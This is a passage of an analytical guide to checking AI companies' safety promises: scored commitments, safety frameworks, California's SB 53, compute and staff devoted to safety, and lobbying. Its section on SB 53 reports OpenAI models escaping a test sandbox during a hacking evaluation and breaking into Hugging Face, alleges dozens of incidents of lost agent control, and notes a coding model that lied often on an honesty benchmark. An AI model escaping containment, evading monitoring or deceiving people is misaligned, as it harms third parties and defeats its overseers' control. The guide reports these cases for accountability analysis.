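The commitments were too loosely worded to check directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. For example, the companies had promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The researchers split this promise into three indicators: whether the company kept the weights in a secure environment, had a program to detect threats from insiders, and limited access to people whose jobs required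 it.

The researchers then wrote criteria for a "yes". To pass on internal red-teaming, a company had to describe it separately from external red-teaming and cover at least misuse, societal risks and national security. Some criteria were stricter than a casual reader of the commitments might expect. For example, IBM and Nvidia both published safety evaluations but failed the indicator for them because their evaluations left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

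Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. If each researcher answered "yes" about half the time, they would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.51. "Moderate" would be a fairer description of this agreement than "substantial", the term Wang and colleagues use. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments, and they sharpened the criteria as disputes came up.

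The average company satisfied about 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 (83 percent), and Apple lowest with four (13 percent), although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Scores also differed greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
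| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues give a lower average for securing weights than the table does, 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The difference comes from how Palantir, a data analysis company, is scored. The table uses the detailed scores, which give Palantir full marks because the researchers did not think it develops frontier models (the most capable ones). Scoring it as zero gives the figures in the abstract. Neither score is quite right, because a company can't keep or break a promise that doesn't apply to it.

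The same problem explains much of the top score. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, so they automatically received all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, Cohere would have scored 35 percent (nine of 26) instead of 43 percent (13 of 30).

Even when a promise applies, keeping it may reveal little about a company's commitment to safety. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. But joining the forum was enough to satisfy two indicators, which could account for about seven points of that gap.

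The researchers also had to decide which models to examine. The companies that signed in July 2023 had made promises only about models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others released by then. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that the promise may not have covered. If it didn't, the promise and the score had different targets, in the sense used by the compatibility principle.

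### When researchers find nothing

The researchers gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no public document showing that the company had satisfied it. A company that did the work but published nothing about it therefore received the same score as one that did nothing.

The scores depend heavily on this rule. If the zeros are treated as unknown, OpenAI satisfied between 25 and 30 of the 30 indicators, so its true score is between 83 and 100 percent. Apple's is between 13 and 100 percent. Because these ranges overlap, they don't establish which company kept more of its promises.

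But missing evidence is easier to interpret for the commitment on public reporting. That was a promise to publish, so a company that published nothing did not keep it. OpenAI missed two of the seven indicators for that commitment and Apple missed six. If we count those as failures and treat every other zero as unknown, OpenAI's upper bound falls to 93 percent and Apple's to 80 percent.

According to their notes on each score, the researchers gave Apple 14 of its 26 zeros because they found no relevant evidence and the other 12 because they judged the evidence they found insufficient. Only one of OpenAI's five zeros was due to a lack of any relevant evidence.

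| How to treat a score of zero | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Always as a failure | 83% | 13% |
| Always as unknown | 83–100% | 13–100% |
| As unknown, except where the company had promised to publish | 83–93% | 13–80% |
| As unknown only where the researchers found nothing | 83–87% | 13–60% |

The third row is the most defensible. The fourth is too harsh on companies that published a little. Apple, for example, described its internal red-teaming without listing the risks it covered, and it may have covered all of them. In the third row the two ranges no longer overlap, so OpenAI scores higher even if Apple gets the benefit of every reasonable doubt, but its lead could be anywhere from three to 80 percentage points.

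Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence, and that only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure. They defend their rule on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies had spoken in favor of transparency. They also argue that companies could probably reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security. This seems right even for model weights, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators. That is a good reason to ask companies to publish more, but it doesn't show that those that published no evidence left their models unprotected.

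Some companies gave more information when asked. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories what they had done. Wang and colleagues had found no evidence of external red-teaming by Amazon. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for risks such as chemical and biological weapons. Wang and colleagues had also found nothing on how Google secured the weights of its Gemini models. Google told the Brennan Center that it trained and stored its models on its own infrastructure, "where we can apply" its security framework.

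Neither reply establishes whether the promise was kept. A company may develop methods with partners without having them attack the finished model, and a company that can apply a security framework may not have done so. Still, the replies are some evidence, so an analyst who had read them could not have written "no evidence found".

The bounds also assume that every "yes" was correct, and some are doubtful. The researchers credited OpenAI with a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws) that covered problems with its models. But according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the program excluded such problems. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms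 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. OpenAI's lower bound, and perhaps those of other companies, may therefore be too high.

### Promises with a due date

A due date makes a promise much easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies late in 2025, and six of the 16 were not among them: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. An outsider can treat silence as failure here because the companies had promised to publish. It is still worth asking each company for an explanation, since one might answer that it no longer trained models powerful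 enough for the promise to apply.

xAI did publish something on time. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes its draft of February 2025 as consisting largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher reports no explanation from xAI for the delay. The article is a piece of advocacy that relies on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, but anyone can check the two dates. An analyst who accepted the placeholders as a framework would have to accept a title page as well, so "late" is the right verdict.

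Model documentation is due more often, and its due date is easier to dispute. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, which describes the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first release experimental. In the White House commitments, it had promised reports on significant new public releases but had not said how soon they would appear. The model card was late if a report is due when the public can first use a model, but letting a company decide when a release stops being experimental also lets it decide when the report is due.

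A more complicated dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons at length before answering. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

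If Gallagher is right about that, Google's first answer was wrong. But the quoted part of the framework commits Google to conducting evaluations, while the Midas Project had asked about publishing them. If Google's second answer is true, Google may have kept this promise without publishing anything. Outsiders can't confirm that answer, so they can't verify whether Google kept the promise.

xAI's case is simpler. In its August 2025 framework, it set a limit on how often a model may lie on MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty. By Gallagher's account, a model that lied more than half the time could not be released. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent. Its explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the framework already contained that exception, xAI broke its promise. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may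 be even more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own. This may be true, but it is an argument about whether the exception would be wise, and the verdict depends on whether xAI had written it down.

### Alleged breaches under California's law

Since January 2026, large developers that violate their own frameworks have risked fines under California's SB 53. In February, the Midas Project made the first well-known accusation of a violation, against OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI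 did not appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such ability in the model, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

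Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The parties disagree about both the wording and the facts. An analyst should use the wording of the framework in force on the day of release. A company's explanation published with the model is useful evidence of what it meant, but can't change what it had promised. OpenAI broke its promise if the framework required the safeguards for every model with a high cybersecurity rating. If OpenAI's reading is correct, whether it kept the promise depends on an ability that nobody could measure properly, so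 outsiders can't verify it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute over wording by revising the framework beforehand, which SB 53 allows.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report a much more serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it exempts the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A developer can therefore keep such an escape secret without violating SB 53.

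In November, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the delay would be strong evidence against the claim of constant oversight, because that claim and the failure to notice the attack concern the same activity at the same time.

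Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. This gap would be a broken promise only if OpenAI had promised to disclose every such incident.

OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed their controls, and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it was working on the problem, which it said "every major AI lab" faced. Whether other labs face the problem is irrelevant to whether OpenAI followed its own policies, though if they do, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its rivals.

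Analysts also need to know which document the law covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as having no binding safeguards and being much thinner than the company's voluntary safety policy. Anthropic could therefore break a promise in the voluntary policy without violating the framework the state enforces.

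SB 53 also sets deadlines. According to the National Law Review, a developer must review its framework at least once a year, update it within 30 days of a material change, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Outsiders can look for the updates. Incident reports, however, go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is not the same as telling the public, as KQED notes, so the state may be the only outsider that knows whether a company met the 15-day deadline.

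### Recording a verdict

For each promise, an analyst should write down the exact wording, the due date, the evidence sought, the company's explanation and a verdict. This is how the record might look for xAI's Seoul promise and for G42's promise of regular internal reports on its capability tests:

| Item | xAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Publish a safety framework for severe risks | Report test results to its governance board and executive committee "at least once every six months" |
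| Due date | Paris summit, February 2025 | Every six months |
| Evidence sought | A public document, with its date. A draft of placeholders appeared in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. | Dated reports or minutes, which are internal |
| Company's explanation | None reported | To be requested |
| Verdict | Late | Unverifiable, unless G42 or an auditor confirms the dates |

The analyst should quote the version of the promise in force on the due date and note any earlier version, because companies sometimes rewrite a promise before it applies. The analyst should also record where they looked for evidence and when, so that someone else can repeat the search.

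The analyst can then choose among five verdicts:

- **Kept:** the company did what it promised by the due date.
- **Late:** it did so after the due date.
- **Partly kept:** it did some of what it promised. The White House commitments specifically mention tests of whether models can copy themselves. Meta told Transformer that it did not run such tests but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a first step towards copying themselves.
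- **Broken:** there is good evidence that it did not do what it promised, or it promised to publish something and hasn't.
- **Unverifiable:** outsiders can't tell.

An unverifiable promise should stay in the total. Suppose 20 of a company's promises fell due in one year, and an analyst finds that it kept 11 on time, kept 2 late and broke 2, but cannot verify the other 5. The company then kept between 55 and 80 percent of its promises on time. Dropping the 5 unverifiable promises would give a single figure of 73 percent, but that assumes the company kept them at the same rate as the other 15.

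Before checking which promises were kept, the analyst should also list every promise that came due in the period. Watchdog groups look for violations, so their lists can show that a company broke a particular promise but not how often it keeps its promises.

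## Measuring the money, computing power, staff and lobbying behind safety

Most safety promises don't specify how much the company will spend on keeping them. A developer could keep every promise and still assign nearly all its new staff and computing power to other work. Figures on how developers divide their resources would show this, but few developers publish any, and those that do choose their own definitions of "safety" and of the total they compare it with.

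### Average and marginal shares

The simplest measure is the average share, such as safety staff divided by all staff. It reflects every hiring decision the company has ever made, including those of managers who left years ago. The marginal share covers only what changed over a period:

marginal share = change in safety staff / change in total staff

If a developer grows from 1,000 to 3,000 employees while its safety staff grow from 100 to 150, safety's average share of staff falls from 10 to 5 percent. Its marginal share is only 2.5 percent, because 50 of the 2,000 new posts are in safety. The company could still truthfully announce that its safety team had grown by half.

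The marginal share is usually better evidence of current priorities, because managers could have divided the new posts differently. It also shows the direction in which the average is moving. If this developer kept hiring in the same proportion until it had 10,000 employees, 325 of them, or 3.25 percent, would work on safety.

The formula gives misleading results when a company shrinks. If the developer cut its staff from 3,000 to 2,800 while hiring ten more safety researchers, its marginal share would be minus 5 percent, even though it had protected safety from the cuts. In such cases, reporting the changes in safety staff and total staff separately is clearer.

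The share of staff who work on safety can fall even if the developer is as committed to safety as before. Suppose the developer needs 60 people to build tests that work on all its products, plus two people per product to run them. It then needs 100 safety staff for 20 products and 150 for 45. Those are the numbers in the example above, so the share could halve while every product got as much attention as before. This explanation is weaker if the newer products are more dangerous, because a model that can act on its own for days needs more checking than one that only answers questions.

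Safety work may also have spread into product teams. If 200 engineers each spend a quarter of their time on it, they add the equivalent of 50 full-time posts, which brings the developer's average share back up to 6.7 percent. A company that gives this explanation should be able to list the engineers' safety tasks and show that someone checks whether they finish them. Otherwise, the engineers may have no time set aside for safety.

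### Money and staff

To estimate a company's total safety spending, an analyst has to add up salaries, computing power, payments to outside testers and grants. Grants are the easiest to find because companies announce them. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire, OpenAI mentioned a $2 million budget for outside research on AI and mental health. It also mentioned a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which planned to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year.

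The $25 billion is for two areas, health and "AI resilience", and OpenAI did not say how much each would get. Even the part for AI resilience may reveal little about how OpenAI weighs safety against releasing models sooner, because paying outsiders to do research does not delay any model. Analysts should also record separately what a donor has announced and what it has paid.

Company accounts can at least show what a developer could afford to spend on safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's S-1, the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A company with that much cash could afford to hire another hundred safety researchers, though it may struggle to find good ones. Salaries are also a poor proxy for safety spending, because computing can cost much more. At $1 million each, 150 researchers cost $150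 million a year, but if safety work used 6 percent of a $10 billion research computing budget, that computing would cost $600 million.

Staff numbers are also hard to get. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time staff, counting each person once. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but didn't say how many people worked in them. Even for Z.ai, the share of staff working on safety can't be calculated, because "10+" has no upper limit and the company didn't give its total headcount.

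The institute also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Other surveys should do the same, because a company has a commercial reason to fund product safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers.

Without headcounts, outsiders often count departures. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left after them. A list of departures can't show whether the safety staff shrank, because it leaves out new hires. Departures are better evidence of how committed a company is to safety when the people leaving had seen how it made decisions and give safety as their reason. Leike, for example, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

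Reorganizations can also make staff counts misleading. Leike and Sutskever's team had about 25 people left when OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned them within the company. An analyst could record a loss of all 25 by counting team members, or no loss by counting employees. The true loss depends on how many of them kept doing safety work.

### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced Leike and Sutskever's Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to this problem over four years.

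OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would obtain later, though many people remember the promise as a fifth of all its computing power. The difference becomes very large when a company grows quickly. For example, a developer might have secured 100 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) when it makes such a promise. If it uses 50 million in the first year and triples its use every year, it will use 2 billion over four years. It could keep its promise with 20 million chip-hours, or 1 percent of that total.

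In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had received far less than 20 percent. Half a dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to the promised amount. One source said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of it in the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

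Leike had already said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost influence after Altman's return. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the majority are right, the team lost resources partly because its advocate had lost influence, and the company's priorities changed without anyone announcing a new policy.

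That July, five senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to safety research (US Senate, 2024). They asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a figure. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company said it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Altman then posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

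The original announcement partly supports Altman, because it did not reserve all the computing power for one team and OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. If OpenAI counts that work towards the 20 percent, it has replaced its original promise with one that is easier to keep.

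The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise as written, but outsiders won't be able to verify whether it has unless it publishes figures. The refusals are still evidence about its priorities, because managers gave the chips to other work even though they could have cited a public commitment and the team was asking for less than the promised amount. They may have doubted that the team's experiments would reduce risk much, in which case the refusals would reflect their beliefs as well as their values.

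Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker article puts the team's share more precisely, at only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The hardware's age matters because older chips do less work per hour. If they do a third as much as the rest, a team with 2 percent of the chip-hours gets only about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

### What developers have disclosed since

Disclosure has mostly declined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and lists computing resources among the major gaps in disclosure.

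According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. Research and development driven by AI itself took about 12 percent.

The gap between this 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent does not show that Anthropic cares less about safety. OpenAI's figure was a promised share of the computing power it had secured by a certain date, while Anthropic's is an estimated share of what it used for research in one week. If Anthropic used half its computing power for research and half to serve customers, the 6 percent would be 3 percent of its total. A single week can also be unusual. If safety normally takes 6 units out of 100, a large training run that adds another 100 units halves the share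 without taking anything from the safety researchers.

Still, Anthropic volunteered a number that critics could easily call low. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also proposed embedding evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor such figures. A year of weekly figures would be much more useful than a single figure, because an analyst could calculate what share of each increase went to safety.

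Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that, according to OpenAI, new safety monitoring had added about 20 percent to the company's computing costs. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise. An overhead of 20 percent means that for every 100 units of computing on monitored work, the company uses another 20 units on monitoring, which is a sixth of the combined total. Monitoring's share of all OpenAI's computing depends on how much of the work the company monitors.

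Spending on monitoring also measures effort rather than protection. If engineers halved the cost of running the same monitor, the overhead would fall from 20 to 10 percent, but the company would be just as safe.

Outsiders could trust all of these figures more if an auditor could check the records behind them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, including details such as the chips, hours and type of work, and publish the share of computing power used for each type. They think companies could cheat a basic version of this scheme, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all computing power, the error could be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

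Their scheme is meant to limit capability research, which makes models more powerful. Reducing the share of computing power spent on that research may not increase the share spent on safety. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of computing power, and 51 percent goes to serving customers.

What a company gives up to provide computing power for safety also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which option sacrifices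 less depends on how much customers would gain once the developer finished its push for more capable models.

In Gan's baseline case, shifting computing power from customers to safety, and shifting more of it early on, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. These numbers come from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for any company. But the comparison is useful to an analyst because two developers that both give safety 6 percent of their computing power may have made very different sacrifices. One may have turned away customers, while the other may have delayed its next model.

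### Deciding what counts as safety research

All these shares depend on which work counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a classification for limiting capability research and acknowledge that its boundaries are fuzzy. Because companies could relabel their projects, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt capability research from the limit. When a company gains from a high safety share, an analyst can likewise count ambiguous work as capability research, though this will sometimes make an honest company look worse than it is.

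The most careful count of published research is now history. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large archive of preprints, read titles and abstracts, and assigned each paper to the category that fitted best. They found 80 papers:

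| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Training models with better human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 |
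| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues counted only safety papers, so their figures show how the companies divided their published safety research, not what share of all their research was about safety. The largest category, human feedback, also has the clearest commercial use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so even a company that cared only about sales would have funded much of this work. An analyst could therefore give two totals, 80 papers with the human-feedback category and 49 without it, and check whether a conclusion holds for both.

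A good score on a safety benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to measure progress on safety, can also be weak evidence that a developer put special effort into safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score based on tests of things like knowledge and reasoning. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models also scored as safer. A developer can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. The progress may be real, since a chatbot that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers, but the developer would have made it anyway by improving the model's general capabilities.

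*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates safety's share of publications from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023. A language model classified each publication as safety work or not based on its title. The estimated share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic.

The fall at Anthropic is surprising given the company's reputation, but it may reflect more writing about products rather than a change in research, an explanation also given in the analysis. Titles can mislead, and a minor blog post counts as much as a year-long project. OpenAI published only about six posts a year on average, so replacing one post of another kind with a safety post would raise the safety share in a typical year by about 17 percentage points.

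Neither count includes unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may keep safety research private because attackers could use it to get around the company's defenses, rivals could use it to improve their own models, or writing papers takes time. A developer that stopped publishing for security reasons would therefore appear less committed to safety by these counts. An auditor could confirm how many staff and how much computing power the private projects use without revealing their results.

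### What companies tell legislators

Many AI executives have called for regulation, and outsiders can compare those calls with how their companies respond to proposed laws. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index records the positions of five American developers on several bills, including SB 1047, a California bill on severe AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, and its successor, SB 53. The index also covers New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which address the most advanced AI.

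| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Concerns, then cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk supported it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | No public position | Industry group opposed | No public position | No public position |
| RAISE Act (2025) | None recorded | None recorded | Industry groups opposed | Opposed through industry groups | No public position |
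| SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Industry group opposed | Industry group opposed | No public position |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Wanted federal leadership | Supported | No public position |

The institute concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The evidence is stronger for some of these companies than for others.

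In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to require licenses and outside audits for AI. That year, OpenAI lobbied European officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. The two positions are consistent only if Altman wanted licensing to start with models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 Altman was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, so the public message and the lobbying then agreed. Comparing his 2023 testimony with the company's later lobbying would mistake a change of mind for a contradiction.

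The entry for OpenAI on SB 53 is also too favorable. OpenAI took no public position on the bill, but it wrote to California's governor that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. A coder who searches only for the bill's number would miss this.

Google DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg has said that AI "can and should be regulated", but the company opposed SB 1047, and TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed SB 53. Part of this gap is between the laboratory and its parent, Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out. A trade group's position is weaker evidence of a company's views than the company's own letter because members may disagree with the group, though a large member that objected could say so publicly.

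There is little legislative evidence against xAI. The index records that its chief executive, Musk, supported SB 1047 and that the company has since taken no position on the other measures. Silence after years of warnings about AI is notable, but it is not opposition, so the case against xAI has to rest mainly on its commercial conduct. The institute is also not a neutral judge. Axios points out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. The company positions it records are more useful than its overall verdict because others can check them.

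### Political spending

Political spending shows how much a company will pay to get the policies it wants, but analysts need to establish whose money it is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and had spent almost $16 million on candidates by May 2026. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group. An analyst should therefore list this spending under Brockman's name, as evidence of what one of the company's most senior leaders wants, and not count it as OpenAI's.

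Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is a large political donation but a small cost to Anthropic, which took in about that much every two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Supporting regulation can also be profitable. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, argues that some large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Mensch runs one of those competitors, but his argument is still worth testing, and one test is whether a bill would require its supporter to do anything new. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic had been doing for years, so the bill required less new work from Anthropic than from a rival with no framework. Support for a rule that would delay Anthropic's own releases would be better evidence of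 its commitment to safety.

### Bad bills and useful amendments

Companies that oppose a safety bill usually say they object to the bill, not to safety. OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would hinder innovation, and Google DeepMind said that state rules could fragment regulation. Such objections can be sincere, since someone who cares about safety could reasonably oppose a badly drafted bill that made developers spend months documenting trivial risks.

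The amendments a company proposes to a safety bill help to show whether its stated support for safety rules is sincere. Suppose a bill requires an outside audit 30 days before every release. One developer objects that small updates would need audits too, and suggests limiting the requirement to models above a stated level of capability. This addresses a specific problem and keeps the protection for the cases that matter most. A second developer suggests requiring audits only "where practicable", and a third wants to delete the requirement. The second proposal would let any company skip the audit, so its effect is close to that of deleting the requirement.

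Real amendments are often harder to classify. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California's legislators to drop most of SB 1047's pre-harm enforcement and to hold companies liable if inadequate precautions led to a catastrophe. The proposal would have weakened the state's power to prevent accidents, but it kept a penalty that gave developers a reason to take care. After legislators changed the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. A company that only wanted to defeat the bill would more likely have raised a new objection.

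A company that prefers federal rules should likewise be able to name a federal rule it would accept. Anthropic drafted one, and in October 2026 The Next Web reported that the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress, had leaked and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

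The draft would also have overridden some state laws, so it should be compared with the laws it would have replaced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the main federal bill in some ways and weaker in others. Given how much state law it would have displaced, he judged it not clearly better than passing nothing.

Anthropic had opposed federal efforts to override state laws in 2025. That is not necessarily a contradiction, since a company can object to removing state rules but accept replacing them with good federal ones. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Its explanation that the wording was imprecise will be much easier to believe if the new version leaves laws such as SB 53 in force or replaces them with duties at least as strict.

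## Reading decisions where safety had a price

Outsiders can examine a single decision, such as whether to sell a finished model in October or hold it back, more closely than budgets or lobbying positions, which take shape over years. A single decision has a date, a price and people who made it. But nearly every decision that looks like a sacrifice for safety also has a commercial explanation, and many that look like neglect have an innocent explanation.

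### A method for one decision

An analyst can work through five steps:

1. List the options the company had at the time, including partial ones such as a release to a few customers.
2. Estimate what the chosen option cost compared with the best alternative.
3. Find out who knew what when they decided.
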